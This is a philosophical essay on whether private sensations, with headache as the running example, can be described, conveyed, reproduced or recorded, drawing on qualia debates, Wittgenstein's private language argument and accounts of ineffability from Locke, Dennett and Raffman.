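# Whether private sensations can be fully described, transmitted or recorded

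## Describing, conveying, reproducing and recording a sensation

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether one person can tell another exactly how a sensation feels. Some hold that no words could do it, while others suspect that the question rests on a confused idea of what a sensation is. Headache is a useful example because almost everyone has had one and doctors have had to work out which questions about it patients can answer.

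A doctor seeing a woman with a throbbing pain behind her left eye will ask whether the pain keeps to one side, whether it pulses, how bad it is and whether climbing stairs makes it worse. The doctor will also ask how long the attacks last, how many she has had, and whether she feels sick or avoids light and noise. These questions follow the criteria for migraine in ICHD-3, the classification of the International Headache Society, and she can answer all of them. Her answers may well be enough for a diagnosis, but they fit many different pains. A patient needs only two of the four pain characteristics on the list, so one patient can qualify with a mild, pulsing pain on one side of the head, and another with a severe, steady pain on both sides that gets worse on the stairs. If the doctor asks what sort of throb it is, the woman may say that it is like last month's but duller. If the doctor then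 asks in what way it is duller, she is likely to feel that she knows the answer but cannot put it into words.

### Phenomenal character and qualia

A person describing a sensation is trying to put into words what philosophers call its phenomenal character, meaning what it is like for her to have it. Michael Tye's *Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of looking at colors in a paint store. What it is like to stare at a bright turquoise patch is quite different from what it is like to stare at a dull brown one, and this is a difference in phenomenal character. A person who attends to the phenomenal character of her experience becomes aware of certain qualities, which many writers call qualia (singular quale).

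C. S. Peirce introduced the word "qualia" to philosophy in 1866. In 1929, C. I. Lewis used it for properties of sense-data, the private, picture-like images through which people perceive objects, according to a theory popular at the time. By the second half of the twentieth century, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers had largely detached the word from that theory and used it as another name for phenomenal character. Stricter uses remain. Tye distinguishes four senses, and in the strictest, qualia are intrinsic, nonphysical and ineffable, and the person who has them cannot be wrong about them. Someone can reject qualia in that sense and two others but still accept them in the broad sense, so Tye advises caution when philosophers say they reject qualia.

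Dennett (1988), in *Quining Qualia*, made the best-known declaration of that sort. Before attacking the idea he set out four properties that tradition gives to qualia:

1. Ineffable. However eloquent the woman is, and however willing and imaginative her audience, she cannot say exactly how her headache feels.
2. Intrinsic. The feel belongs to the experience by itself, apart from its relations to anything else, as an object has its mass whatever its surroundings but has its weight only where there is gravity. Tradition adds that such a feel is simple, with no parts to analyse. This is meant to explain some of the ineffability, since a simple quality offers nothing to get hold of when describing it to someone who has never met it.
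3. Private. Nobody can compare her headache with another person's, because any test of behaviour or physiology would miss the feel itself.
4. Directly apprehensible. She is acquainted with the feel of her headache simply by having it.

Dennett denies that anything in experience is special in these ways. He anticipated the objection that nobody had ever meant anything so strong, and considered a milder definition from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, on which qualia are just the "qualitative or phenomenal" features that make sense experiences resemble and differ from one another in quality. It seems certain that some such features exist, but Dennett replied that this depends on what "phenomenal" means. Some of his visual states tend to make him think about going to bed, which he can notice by introspection, and he asked whether this counts as a phenomenal feature of them. He suspected that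 anyone who tried to draw the line would slide back towards the ineffable and the private. Frankish (2012) agrees in *Quining diet qualia*, arguing that no distinctive notion remains once the strong properties are removed.

Schwitzgebel thinks that examples can pick out phenomenal consciousness, though a definition in other words cannot. In *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, a reply to a later paper by Frankish, he lists things that are plainly experiences (the pain of a headache, a mental image of the Eiffel Tower, sudden fear on the road) and things that plainly are not, such as the growth of one's fingernails, and trusts the reader to notice the obvious difference. This procedure does not require experiences to be simple, ineffable, intrinsic, private or immediately apprehended. He guesses that all of those claims are false as generalisations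 about experience.

His approach has a clear advantage in the case of the woman with the headache, because it leaves open whether she can describe her sensation. It introduces "phenomenal character" by example, whereas defining qualia as ineffable rules out a description from the start. Sceptics can partly accept this approach, since Dennett himself grants that conscious experience is real and has properties that make things seem one way rather than another.

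### Four tasks

People who ask whether anyone could "transmit" a headache may mean any of four things. Describing a sensation means giving words or numbers that pick it out from a set of alternatives. Conveying it means getting a listener to know what it is like. Reproducing it means causing another person to have a sensation that feels the same, and recording it means storing enough information for someone to describe or reproduce it later. Doing one of these does not necessarily accomplish the others.

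Describing a sensation is different from conveying it. A man blind from birth can learn the manufacturer's code for Tye's turquoise and use it to order the right tin and distinguish it from every other colour in the catalogue. He then has a good description but is no closer to knowing what turquoise looks like. Strictly, the code identifies a paint, and it identifies a sensation only for a certain kind of viewer in a certain light. Dennett illustrates the same gap between stimulus and sensation with orange juice, which tastes much sweeter to him on the first sip than on the second if he eats some pancake and maple syrup in between.

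A describer need not have the sensation being described. Dennett imagines a winery that replaces its tasters with a machine. Given a sample, the machine produces a chemical assay and describes the wine as a velvety Pinot that lacks stamina. It might well be more accurate and consistent than human tasters, but Dennett expects most readers to feel certain that it would enjoy nothing. He thinks they should distrust that certainty. Still, the example is a good reason not to judge how well someone has conveyed a taste by how well they can sort wines.

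A sensation can also be reproduced, more crudely, without being described. A blow to the head may give a second person a headache that happens to feel like the woman's, even though nobody has said what either pain is like. The example has some medical support. According to ICHD-3, headaches after a head injury have no known features that distinguish them from other kinds, and they most often resemble migraine or tension-type headache. But the blow does not quite convey the woman's headache, because the second person learns what that sort of headache is like without learning that the woman has one. Someone would have to add that the woman's feels the same, and the second person would need some reason to believe it.

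A person can know what a sensation is like without being able to record it. Tye describes someone looking at a rose of one exact shade, red-17. While she looks, she knows what it is like to see that shade. Later, when she is shown samples of red-17 and red-18, she cannot reliably say which matches the rose, because her memory for colour is less precise than her sight. If pain is like colour in this way, a woman who calls her headache duller than last month's is comparing a detailed sensation with a less detailed memory of another.

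Suppose a woman keeps a headache diary in a code of her own invention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* points out that someone else could in principle decipher a personal code, however obscure. But the decipherer would get at most a description from the page. Whether that description would allow anyone, including the woman, to have the same feeling again is a separate question.

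### Only I can have it, only I can know it

The objection that nobody can pass on a sensation because sensations are private draws on two senses of "private", one about ownership and the other about knowledge. Schroeder (2024), in *Can I Have Your Pain?*, finds both in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein discusses the claim that another person cannot have my pains and the claim that only I can know whether I am really in pain.

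Raleigh's *Phenomenal Privacy, Similarity and Communicability* defines both more precisely. An element of someone's experience is metaphysically private if it could not also be part of another person's experience. It is epistemically private if no other person could know whether, or how, it resembles the elements of their own experience. The second definition concerns how a sensation feels, while the sentence from Wittgenstein concerns only whether someone is in pain. The doctor may have no doubt that the woman is in pain, and may know that the pain throbs, but have little idea how it feels beyond that.

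The philosopher Anthony Kenny, whom Schroeder discusses, thought that owning a sensation does not bring exclusive knowledge of it. Your sneeze is yours and cannot be mine, but I can still know about it. Schroeder answers that a sneeze, unlike a pain, is a visible event in public space, so the comparison blocks the inference less easily than Kenny hoped. That seems right, but it also shows that the question depends on whether there is any way to learn about a pain other than by feeling it, rather than on who owns the pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pain* carefully states the usual view that no one else has access to my pain in the way that I do, by feeling it. That leaves room for other ways. A doctor, for instance, may infer from young children's behaviour that light and noise trouble them. Against the stronger claim that only I can know I am in pain, *Epistemic Privacy of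 Experience* (2024), a chapter on Wittgenstein, gives his reply that in the ordinary sense of "know" other people very often know when I am in pain.

Whether a sensation can belong to only one person is open to dispute. Márton and Tőzsér (2016), in *Physicalism and the Privacy of Conscious Experience*, imagine a patient, Mary, who has lost the part of the brain that produces pain in the lower back. Surgeons route her nerves through the corresponding part of Juliette's brain and back to her own. When something goes wrong in Mary's back, a single set of physical processes causes both women to feel pain. Márton and Tőzsér argue that if mental states depend wholly on physical ones, the two women feel the same pain. One objection is that the shared tissue has different connections in each woman, so the physical basis of the pain is not the same. They reply that those connections need not be part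 of that basis, which is plausible only if the brain is fairly modular. They conclude that one must either accept that pains can be shared or deny that the mind depends wholly on the body.

Most hopes of transmitting a sensation do not depend on whether only one person can have a particular headache. The woman's headache on Tuesday afternoon is a single episode, but the way it feels is a type, which can recur. When people say "my headache returned", an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can mean that a new episode feels like the old one. Tye, in a passage that Raleigh quotes, makes the same distinction between persons, saying that only you can have that very pain but someone else could conceivably have one that felt just like it. If "only I can have this headache" is true, it is true of the episode, whereas describing, conveying, reproducing or recording how the headache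 feels concerns the type. Types can be broad or narrow. "Throbbing headache" covers a vast range of episodes, "throbbing headache behind the left eye" covers fewer, and the narrowest type covers only those that feel exactly like hers.

Raleigh argues that if experiences are metaphysically private, two people's sensations can never appear together in one consciousness, so there is no fact of the matter about whether they feel alike. On that view, it is meaningless to say that two people's sensations feel the same, and nobody could succeed or fail at reproducing one person's headache in another. Raleigh presents this as an unwelcome result of metaphysical privacy. A reader who finds it obvious that two people can have headaches that feel alike may take the argument as a reason to reject metaphysical privacy.

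### Specifying to arbitrary precision

The woman wanted to say *exactly* how her headache feels, but she might be satisfied with specifying it to arbitrary precision, which is a weaker aim. Defining this aim requires a set of candidate sensations and a measure of how far apart any two of them are. Her sensation *s* can be specified to arbitrary precision if, for every tolerance ε greater than zero, some finite description fits *s* and fits only candidates within ε of *s*.

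Suppose headaches differed only in how fast they throb. If a person describing her headache gives the rate as 1.3 throbs a second, rounded to one decimal place, every rate consistent with her description is within a tenth of the true one. If she gives it as 1.34, they are all within a hundredth. Each further digit narrows the range by a factor of ten, so she can meet any tolerance with a finite number of digits.

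An exact description would be a single finite *D* that fits *s* and no candidate that feels different. Arbitrary precision requires only that there be a description for every tolerance, and the description may have to grow as the tolerance shrinks. An exact description meets every tolerance at once, so exactness guarantees arbitrary precision, but the reverse fails. For example, if the true rate is a decimal that never ends or repeats, writing out any finite number of digits only approximates it. Some such numbers can be described exactly in another way, such as "the square root of 2". Most have no finite description in any one language, because all of a language's finite descriptions can be put in a numbered list, and the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that no numbered list includes every point in a continuous range.

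Both ideas apply only to describing a sensation. The blind man could receive longer and longer paint codes, each specifying the shade more precisely, without learning what it looks like. The definition also doesn't limit the description's length, measured in bits.

If sensations vary in discrete steps, an approximate description can be enough to identify a headache exactly. Every other possible headache would differ from it by at least some minimum amount, so a description with a smaller tolerance than that would fit only the one. The size of any such steps depends on how one measures the distance between two headaches. There is an obvious measure for the rate of throbbing but not for the whole feel of a headache, and a claim to have specified that feel to within one per cent is meaningless until someone supplies a measure.

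## Wittgenstein on private sensations and the words for them

A longer description of a headache can help only if its words mean something about how headaches feel. On one natural view, the woman gives "throbbing" its meaning by attending to the pain behind her eye and saying the word to herself. From then on, when she uses the word, it stands for that feeling. Law (2025), in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument*, finds a sweeping version of this view in the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that a speaker's words stand for ideas in his own mind, hidden from everyone else. Bertrand Russell came close to it in a lecture quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where he said that the vocabulary of a logically perfect language would be largely private to one speaker. If this view is right, a doctor who writes "throbbing" in the notes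 can only guess that the patient means the same thing by it.

Wittgenstein attacked the view in his *Philosophical Investigations*, published in 1953, two years after his death. He asked whether there could be a language whose words refer to the speaker's immediate private sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. Law points out that a diary in a code others could break, such as Samuel Pepys's, would not count. Philosophers call this discussion the private language argument, though Wittgenstein never used the phrase. They disagree about whether it is one argument, so any list of its premises is a reconstruction. Munz's *Discussions of a Private Language* (2024) contrasts Peter Hacker, who finds several arguments in the text, with Barry Stroud, who thinks Wittgenstein was not trying to prove a philosophical thesis.

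### The diary

In remark 258 someone decides to keep a diary about a sensation that comes and goes, writing "S" in a calendar on every day he has it. He cannot define "S" in other words, because other people could then learn what it means. Instead he concentrates on the sensation while he writes the sign, as if he were pointing to it inwardly. This is meant to fix the meaning of "S", so that he remembers the connection correctly in future. But he has no criterion for what counts as correct. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Wittgenstein concludes that it makes no sense to talk about "right" here.

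The argument can be set out like this:

1. A sign names a sensation only if there is a standard that makes later uses of it correct or incorrect.
2. The diarist has nothing that could supply the standard except his memory of connecting "S" with the sensation.
3. His memory cannot supply it, because nothing separates remembering the connection correctly from seeming to remember it.
4. So there is no standard, and "S" names nothing.

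Premise 1 is hard to deny as it stands. If nothing would count as a misuse of "S", writing it in the calendar records nothing. Some readers add a further requirement. Law quotes Hans-Johann Glock, who holds that a standard must be something people could, at least in principle, use to tell correct applications from incorrect ones. Law objects by describing a prisoner in solitary confinement who writes "!" in his diary on days when he sees a rat. After some weeks he wonders whether the sign marks the days with a rat or the days without one. He wrote down no key and has nobody to ask. Law says the prisoner has still been following a rule all along, because he has reliably applied the sign as he first intended.

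The example of the prisoner does show that someone can follow a rule without being able to check it at the time. It is less useful for private sensations, because whether a rat is in the cell doesn't depend on what the prisoner thinks, and a guard at the door could have kept a tally.

It is also unclear whether Wittgenstein thought a statement must be checkable to be meaningful. In the Oxford thesis *Subjective Experience*, Hardy (1976) argues that he did. But Munz cites Peter Geach's recollection of lectures from 1946–47, in which Wittgenstein discussed Lytton Strachey's description of Queen Victoria's dying thoughts. As Geach remembered it, Wittgenstein expressly denied that the description was meaningless just because nobody could verify it, since it had meaning through its connection with the wider public practice of describing what people think. The surviving lecture notes are less clear,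 and in Geach's own notes Wittgenstein says that the description, as it stands, has no use at all.

Premise 2 is true because Wittgenstein sets up the case that way. It would be false of the woman with the headache, who holds her head, lies down in a dark room and snaps at people who turn on the light. Anyone who lived with her could learn roughly when to expect an "S" in her diary. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mostly on premise 3.

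### Ayer's reply

A. J. Ayer made the best-known objection to premise 3 in 1954, in a symposium with Rush Rhees that, according to Munz, began the debate. Wittgenstein had compared the diarist to a man who tries to confirm the time of a train by picturing a page of the timetable. If the man cannot test the picture, it confirms nothing. Wittgenstein likened this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

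Ayer answered that the man is in a similar position when he looks at the real timetable. He still has to recognise the figures printed on it or, if he asks someone else, the words he hears. Every check ends with somebody recognising something without a further check. If unaided recognition is good enough there, Ayer saw no reason why it should not be good enough for a sensation.

This is a good reply to anyone who rests the argument on the unreliability of memory, as many of its early defenders did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the argument never depended on reliability. A memory can be accurate or inaccurate only if there was something definite to remember. The man at the station may misread 8.15 as 8.45, but the timetable does give a definite time. In the diarist's case, the doubt is about the original ceremony. If it established no way of using "S", he has nothing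 to remember, correctly or incorrectly, even if he feels that he remembers. Putnam (1984) makes the related complaint that Ayer and Russell simply posit an unanalysed act of "primary recognition" that connects a sign to things not present to the mind at the time.

Wittgenstein thinks the ceremony fails because pointing leaves open too many possible meanings. Law illustrates this with the made-up word "tove". Someone who points at a pencil and says "tove" might mean pencils, that one pencil, yellow, wooden things or writing implements. In the same way, "S" might cover all pains, all headaches, only throbbing ones, or only throbs exactly as strong as this one. The diarist cannot settle the matter by adding that "S" names a kind of sensation, because "sensation" belongs to the public language and he is trying to define "S" without relying on any existing words.

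Law objects that the point about "tove" shows at best that no language can start with a bare act of pointing. Public language must therefore have started in some other way, and he asks why one person could not develop a private language in that same way. Wittgenstein's defenders can reply that public language grew out of reactions that people share, such as looking where someone points or crying when hurt, and that somebody whose sensations had no outward expression could not start there. This doesn't prove that such a person could not start somewhere else, but the defender of private language still has to explain how "S" got its meaning.

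Ayer's second example was a Robinson Crusoe who grows up alone on his island and invents words for the plants and animals. Ayer asked why he could not also invent words for his sensations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Crusoe could invent a language because he lives among things that exist independently of his impressions, and he could correlate signs with those things. His sensation words need not be a problem either, because he would limp and groan like anyone else, and a visitor who watched him for long enough could learn what he meant.

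### The manometer, and Kripke's community

In remark 270 Wittgenstein gives "S" a use. The diarist discovers that whenever he has the sensation, a manometer shows that his blood pressure has risen. From then on he can report a rise without the instrument. Wittgenstein says it no longer matters whether the diarist has recognised the sensation correctly, because his reports about his blood pressure are right even if he regularly gets the sensation wrong. Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that looks like part of a machine but is connected to nothing.

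The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads the manometer example as giving "S" a meaning, but a public one. "S" could mean the sensation of one's blood pressure rising, or even just that it is rising. Similarly, if a certain dull throb always came an hour before the woman was sick, an "S" in her headache diary would be a useful warning to her and her doctor, whether or not the throb felt quite the same each time. She might protest that she had meant to record how it felt. The manometer example shows that the success of the warnings is no evidence that she did so, but it doesn't show that she failed.

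In a 1982 book, Saul Kripke argued that meaning depends on other people rather than on instruments. His main example is a man who has never added a number as large as 57. All the man's past answers fit addition, but they also fit a rule Kripke calls "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The man's past answers can't establish whether he meant "plus" or "quus", and neither can any instructions he gave himself, since those could also be interpreted in more than one way. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that no fact about the man establishes which he meant. Instead, other people are entitled to say that he means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough. A private language is therefore impossible, since by definition nobody else could be in a position to agree or disagree with its speaker.

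Kripke's account has problems both as a reading of Wittgenstein and as a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Wittgenstein states the paradox about rules and then dismisses it as a misunderstanding in the next paragraph, and that the diary passages would be superfluous if Kripke were right. Wright (1984) holds that the community ultimately does no better than the private diarist where objective meaning is concerned. If one person's feeling that he is going on in the same way is not enough to make him right, it is unclear how a million people sharing that feeling could make them right. In any case, Kripke's problem applies to sums as much as to sensations, so it gives no special reason to think that sensations are hard to put into words.

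### The beetle in the box

People do talk about their headaches, and Wittgenstein suggested how they learn to. A child hurts himself and cries, and adults teach him exclamations and later sentences to use in place of crying. "It hurts" is at first a new way of behaving when in pain, and does not describe the crying. On this account, the word is connected from the start to behaviour and circumstances that other people can observe, so the child does not need to look inward and attach a label.

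Remark 293 describes what would follow if he did. Everyone has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle". Each person can see inside his own box but never inside another's, and he says that his own is all he has to tell him what a beetle is. The boxes might hold quite different things, or things that keep changing, or nothing. If "beetle" has a use in these people's language all the same, it is not as the name of the thing in the box, which cancels out. (Wittgenstein raises a similar possibility about colour, that one part of mankind has one sensation of red and another part a different one, and Dennett later used the beetle in his own attack on qualia.)

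Readers have drawn opposite lessons from this because Wittgenstein's conclusion is conditional. He says that *if* sensation words work on the model of "object and designation", the object drops out as irrelevant. One reader finds that result absurd and rejects the model. Pain is plainly relevant to talk about pain, and Wittgenstein agrees that no difference could be greater than the one between pain-behaviour with pain and pain-behaviour without it. He calls the sensation "not a *something*, but not a *nothing* either". On this reading, "headache" was never a label for a hidden object, so the word can't fail to describe one. When the woman has told the doctor where it hurts, how badly and with what sort of throb, she has communicated everything her words should have communicated. Another reader is sure that there is something in the box, because she has a headache and can feel it. If her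 words work only through what other people can observe, then they leave out the feeling itself, which is what she most wanted to communicate.

Hardy keeps the model but denies that anything drops out. He thinks that a sensation's inner quality and its public surroundings together identify it, and that a word such as "pain" must refer to the same quality in everyone. If public surroundings were enough, he argues, a person could know what "pain" meant without ever having been in pain, and might fail to recognise the first pain he felt. Hardy finds this unacceptable for "pain" but perhaps tolerable for a more specific word like "headache". A weakness of his view is that it relies on an inference from one's own case to everyone else's. He accepts that the inference leaves room for doubt and says that people take the rest on faith. In the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein also asks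 whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word, but he turns at once to how anybody could find out. He rejected introspection as a method, writing that it was a sign of a fundamental misunderstanding to study one's present headache in order to solve the philosophical problem of sensation.

The beetle is an odd comparison for a headache because nothing anybody does in the story depends on what is in the boxes. A headache makes people lie down, and they would stop doing so if it turned into a pleasant tingle. The story shows at most that a feature of a sensation plays no part in the meaning of a word if it makes no difference to anything people say or do, and much of what the woman feels does make a difference.

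### Fine detail

The woman can name her headache but cannot say how it is duller than last month's, and it is not obvious that the private language argument applies to that difficulty. Recent accounts suggest that the argument's target is much narrower. Law describes its aim as showing that nobody can introduce a meaningful sign for a *necessarily* private inner thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Robert Fogelin for treating the diarist as an ordinary living person who records a sensation that he finds impossible to describe to anyone. The woman's position is close to that of Fogelin's diarist, so on the Encyclopedia's reading the diary passage is not about her but about a speaker with no public language or behaviour to draw on.

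The argument therefore doesn't stop her from writing "S" for the new, duller throb. The words "headache", "throb" and "duller" have already settled what sort of thing "S" stands for, but not how narrow that sort is. Law notes that someone who defines a colour word must make clear whether it covers all yellows or only lemon yellow. A painted card can do this for colours, and anyone can compare it with a new sample later, but the woman has no such card for her throb. If "S" means throbs *exactly* like Tuesday's, and two throbs could differ without her ever reacting to them differently, premise 3 becomes a worry again, because nothing seems to separate the same throb from one that merely seems the same.

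Still, the worry applies only to the finest differences between sensations. For coarser ones, she can also consider, for example, whether she can work through the pain or would prefer last month's. If her reports prove reliable wherever someone can check them, that gives some reason to trust her about differences nobody else can check. Geach's story about Queen Victoria similarly suggests that an unverifiable description can get its sense from the practice around it. The argument doesn't show that words for sensations must fail beyond a certain level of detail.

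### The aroma of coffee

Remark 610, much later in the book, deals with a difficulty that has little to do with privacy. Wittgenstein tells the reader to describe the aroma of coffee and asks why it can't be done. Everyone in the room can smell the same cup, so nobody is trying to name something only one person can observe. He asks whether we lack the words, what we lack them for, and where we get the idea that such a description must be possible. He quotes William James's remark that our vocabulary is inadequate, and asks why, in that case, we don't introduce a new one.

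Wittgenstein's earlier remarks about description help to explain the questions. An engineer may have a cross-section of a machine and an elevation with measurements. Wittgenstein calls such descriptions instruments for particular uses, and neither is *the* description of the machine. Similarly, we can't tell whether a description of the aroma is right until we know its purpose, such as helping a coffee merchant distinguish two roasts. Merchants with that purpose can agree on new words by smelling the same samples.

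Wittgenstein also asks whether the reader has ever felt the lack of such a description, apparently expecting the answer no. The woman would answer yes, since she felt it when the doctor asked in what way the throb was duller. But she would have to say what she wanted the description for. If the doctor wants to distinguish this kind of attack from last month's, a few new words and some practice using them might be enough, and James's diagnosis would be correct. She may instead want a friend who has never had a headache to know what hers is like, and then it is much less clear that the problem is a lack of words.

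## Why sensations seem impossible to put into words

If James was right that our vocabulary is the problem, people could solve it by coining more words. Two centuries earlier, John Locke had argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that no number of words could describe the simplest sensations. Dennett thinks sensations are hard to describe for nearly the opposite reason, because they carry too much information to fit into a sentence. Other writers blame memory or the slowness of language. The writers disagree about whether new words or more practice would help the woman with the headache.

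### Too simple to define

According to Locke, to define a word is to show its meaning using several other words that are not synonyms of it. Each of those words stands for its own idea. Together, these ideas can make up a complex idea, such as that of a rainbow, but not a simple idea, which has no parts. The names of simple ideas, such as red or the taste of pineapple, therefore have no definitions. Some words must go undefined in any case, because if every word in a definition needed its own definition, the process would never end.

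Locke thought words could not convey a new sensation, and he invited anyone who disagreed to try giving someone the taste of a pineapple in words. Comparing it to tastes the listener already knows brings them closer, but it only calls to mind those other tastes, which are still very different from pineapple. Locke told of a studious blind man who boasted that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Knowing the cause of a sensation doesn't convey it either. Someone might know exactly how a sharp piece of steel is shaped and how it moves, and get no idea from that of the pain it can cause.

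Locke drew the limit narrowly, however. A person who has seen all the colours but never a rainbow can learn from a description what a rainbow looks like. A blind man can learn from words what a statue is, because touch has already given him the idea of shape. Locke even thought that the names of simple ideas, though impossible to define, cause fewer misunderstandings than most words do, since someone who has seen the whiteness of snow or milk is unlikely to misapply "white".

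Much of the woman's headache can be described by its parts, as the rainbow can. It has a location, a rhythm and a strength, and a listener who has felt these in other pains can combine them. Locke's argument applies only to whatever is left after she has described all such features, and it is hard to be sure that what is left has no parts.

Jakab (2000) argues in *Ineffability of qualia* that many sensory experiences are representations with no constituent structure. They indicate that something is present, as a warning light does, but carry no further information about it. Sentences do have structure, so there is nothing in such an experience for the mechanisms that turn perceptions into sentences to convert. A person can only attach a word to the whole experience by association. If a listener has never attached a word to an experience of that kind, no description will produce it in them.

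Metzinger and Walde's *Commentary on Jakab's Ineffability of Qualia* sets out Jakab's two conditions for an experience to have structure. A person must be able to pick out its constituents by introspection, and each constituent must be an experience that could occur without the rest. Orange meets both conditions, because people can notice red and yellow in it and can see either colour alone. Pure red has a hue, a saturation and a brightness, but it fails the second condition because nobody can experience a hue without brightness.

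Metzinger and Walde agree that no description will give the experience to someone who has never had it, but they deny that this is because sensations lack structure. If red turned out to have parts, those parts would either be simple, and just as hard to describe, or have parts of their own, and so on without end. At every stage, a speaker would have expressed only the structure. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that finding parts in red would be enough to make it expressible to a blind man. It is weaker when the listener already has names for some of the parts, because the description can stop there. Locke had already used a very similar regress to show that definitions must end in words people learn from experience.

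Metzinger and Walde also have an empirical objection. When one uniform colour fills the whole visual field (a Ganzfeld), the colour usually fades within three to six minutes. In W. Cohen's experiments, published in the 1950s, about 80 per cent of reports after three minutes described a colourless field, and 5 of 16 observers lost visual experience altogether. One person described feeling blind and "not even seeing blackness". Metzinger and Walde conclude that colours are aspects of a larger experience, normally of an object against a background, rather than building blocks that could exist alone, which counts against Jakab's second condition. It is a weaker objection to Locke, since a colour that people can see only in contrast with something else may still have no parts for a definition to list.

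### Too much to say

Dennett imagines that he knows the osprey's cry only from a bird book, which describes it as a series of short, sharp, annoyed-sounding whistles. The description rules out many birds but leaves a wide range of cries that he could tell apart if he heard them. When he then hears an osprey, he finds that the book was accurate, but the sound narrows the range much further than the words did. A listener may be tempted to give this new quality a private name, "S", and conclude that nobody could describe it.

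He thinks this exaggerates what he has learned. After hearing one cry, he doesn't know whether a cry half an octave higher would also be an osprey's, or which changes in the sound he would fail to notice. Something in him responds to a property of the cry, and he can refer to that property without knowing what it is. To find out, he would have to try out many sounds. Until then the cry is ineffable in practice, partly because nobody has done the tests and partly because his hearing is sensitive to so much detail.

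Dennett uses a spy trick from the case of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to show how something can be too detailed to describe. Two people who will need to identify each other each receive half of a torn Jell-O box. Anyone could copy a straight cut, but a tear leaves such an irregular edge that forging a matching half is practically impossible. If M is the shape that fits one of the halves, then according to Dennett, the only readily available way to specify M is to point to that half and say that M is the shape it fits.

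This is no longer true of cardboard. A scanner that measured a twenty-centimetre edge every tenth of a millimetre could record it as a list of 2,000 numbers, and a laser cutter could use the list to make a piece that fits. The list describes M and, as Dennett said of any such description, would also be a recipe for making another M. The shape can therefore be described, but a spy with half a box, no instruments and a few minutes to talk would struggle to do it. His half will fit its partner even though it carries no list of measurements. People seem to recognise an osprey or a kind of headache in much the same way, without being able to list the features they are responding to. That supports Dennett's view that the obstacle is practical.

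The comparison is less helpful for understanding how a sensation could be conveyed. Anyone with the scanner's numbers can plot them and see the shape, but a person deaf from birth who has the osprey's cry as a list of numbers seems no better off than the blind man with his paint code.

Anyone with a guitar can try the last of the three examples. Many people who pluck the open low E string hear a single sound that they can only call guitarish. If they pluck it again while touching it lightly above the octave fret, they hear a purer note an octave higher. When they pluck the open string a third time, they can hear that higher note in the sound, and can describe what had seemed to be one indivisible quality as two notes together. The overtones were there from the start, and they could tell a guitar from a lute by responding to them.

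The guitar string example partly reconciles the two opposed explanations. A sensation can carry a great deal of information and still seem simple, because the person who has it cannot yet distinguish its parts. Dennett thinks the supposed simplicity of qualia is an illusion of this sort. There is a limit to what a person can distinguish and describe at any moment, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer that experience contains anything absolutely indescribable. He is right about that, because even if something is left undescribed every day, it need not always be the same thing. But one success with a guitar string doesn't show that the limit can keep moving indefinitely.

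De Léon (1997), in *The Qualities of Qualia*, takes a counterexample from the philosopher William Seager. Astronauts in orbit sometimes see very brief flashes of light when energetic particles strike just a few receptors in the retina. Such a flash can carry hardly any information, yet Seager holds that its quality is as impossible to convey as any other. Being slightly drunk is another awkward case, since it seems to be a change in how a person processes information, not the detection of some intricate property. The flash is a strong counterexample, but only to part of Dennett's account. An astronaut can describe it well enough to a colleague as white, tiny and over in an instant. Only someone who had never seen light would still have no idea of it, and richness of information does not explain that well.

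### Too fine to recognise again

A person may be unable to describe a sensation that is neither very simple nor very rich because she cannot recognise it when it recurs. Raffman, in *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993), argues that this is common in music. To learn the name of a sound by listening, a person has to store the sound together with its name, and so must be able to recognise it later. Trained listeners can do this with the intervals of the Western scale, such as the major sixth. They can also hear that one major sixth is a little wider than another, but cannot say afterwards exactly which width they heard. Raffman calls these finer differences nuances. If nobody can recognise a particular nuance again, nobody can learn to name it by ear. She does not count ignorance as ineffability, because a listener who has never learned to tell a chord's first inversion from its second can be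 taught to do so.

In the laboratory studies she cites, listeners who know roughly what to expect can detect when an interval is out of tune by as little as a sixth to a twentieth of a tone. The categories they can name are half a tone apart, so each name covers roughly three to ten intervals that a good listener can distinguish.

Some psychologists doubted that musicians hear nuances at all. In a 1977 study by Siegel and Siegel, musicians judging intervals one at a time called them in tune about 80 per cent of the time, whether they were flat, sharp or correct. Raffman replied that orchestras spend minutes tuning before every concert and that musicians lose their jobs for playing out of tune. She also cited an experiment by Bharucha and Stoeckig, in which listeners judged whether a chord was an eighth of a tone out more quickly and accurately if they had just heard a harmonically related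 one. The Siegels' result may even support her view, because judging an interval on its own requires comparing it with a standard held in memory, which she says people cannot do finely.

Colours seem to behave in the same way, as with Tye's rose. Metzinger and Walde, drawing on a later paper by Raffman, say that the only exact shades people can reliably recognise again are pure red, yellow, green and blue. They suggest that evolution had little reason to do better, because telling ripe fruit from rotten requires fine comparisons among things in view, whereas remembering every shade would burden memory for little benefit. They also make the stronger claim that people cannot form concepts of most exact shades, and so cannot think or talk about them.

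Mandik (2011), in *Color-consciousness conceptualism*, suspects that a failure attributed to memory is really a failure of perception. People can confuse similar shades after only a few seconds, which is a short time in which to forget something they had fully perceived. Perhaps each of two similar blues looks simply light blue when seen alone, and looks darker or lighter only beside the other. Surroundings do affect how colours look, but Mandik admits that the simplest version of his proposal has trouble with an experiment designed to control for them, and he goes on to refine it. If something like his proposal is right, "light blue" may leave out much less than Raffman thinks, because the viewer had no more exact shade in mind. He adds that comparing the ten million or so colours people can distinguish with the eleven basic colour words of English is misleading, since speakers can combine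 words into phrases.

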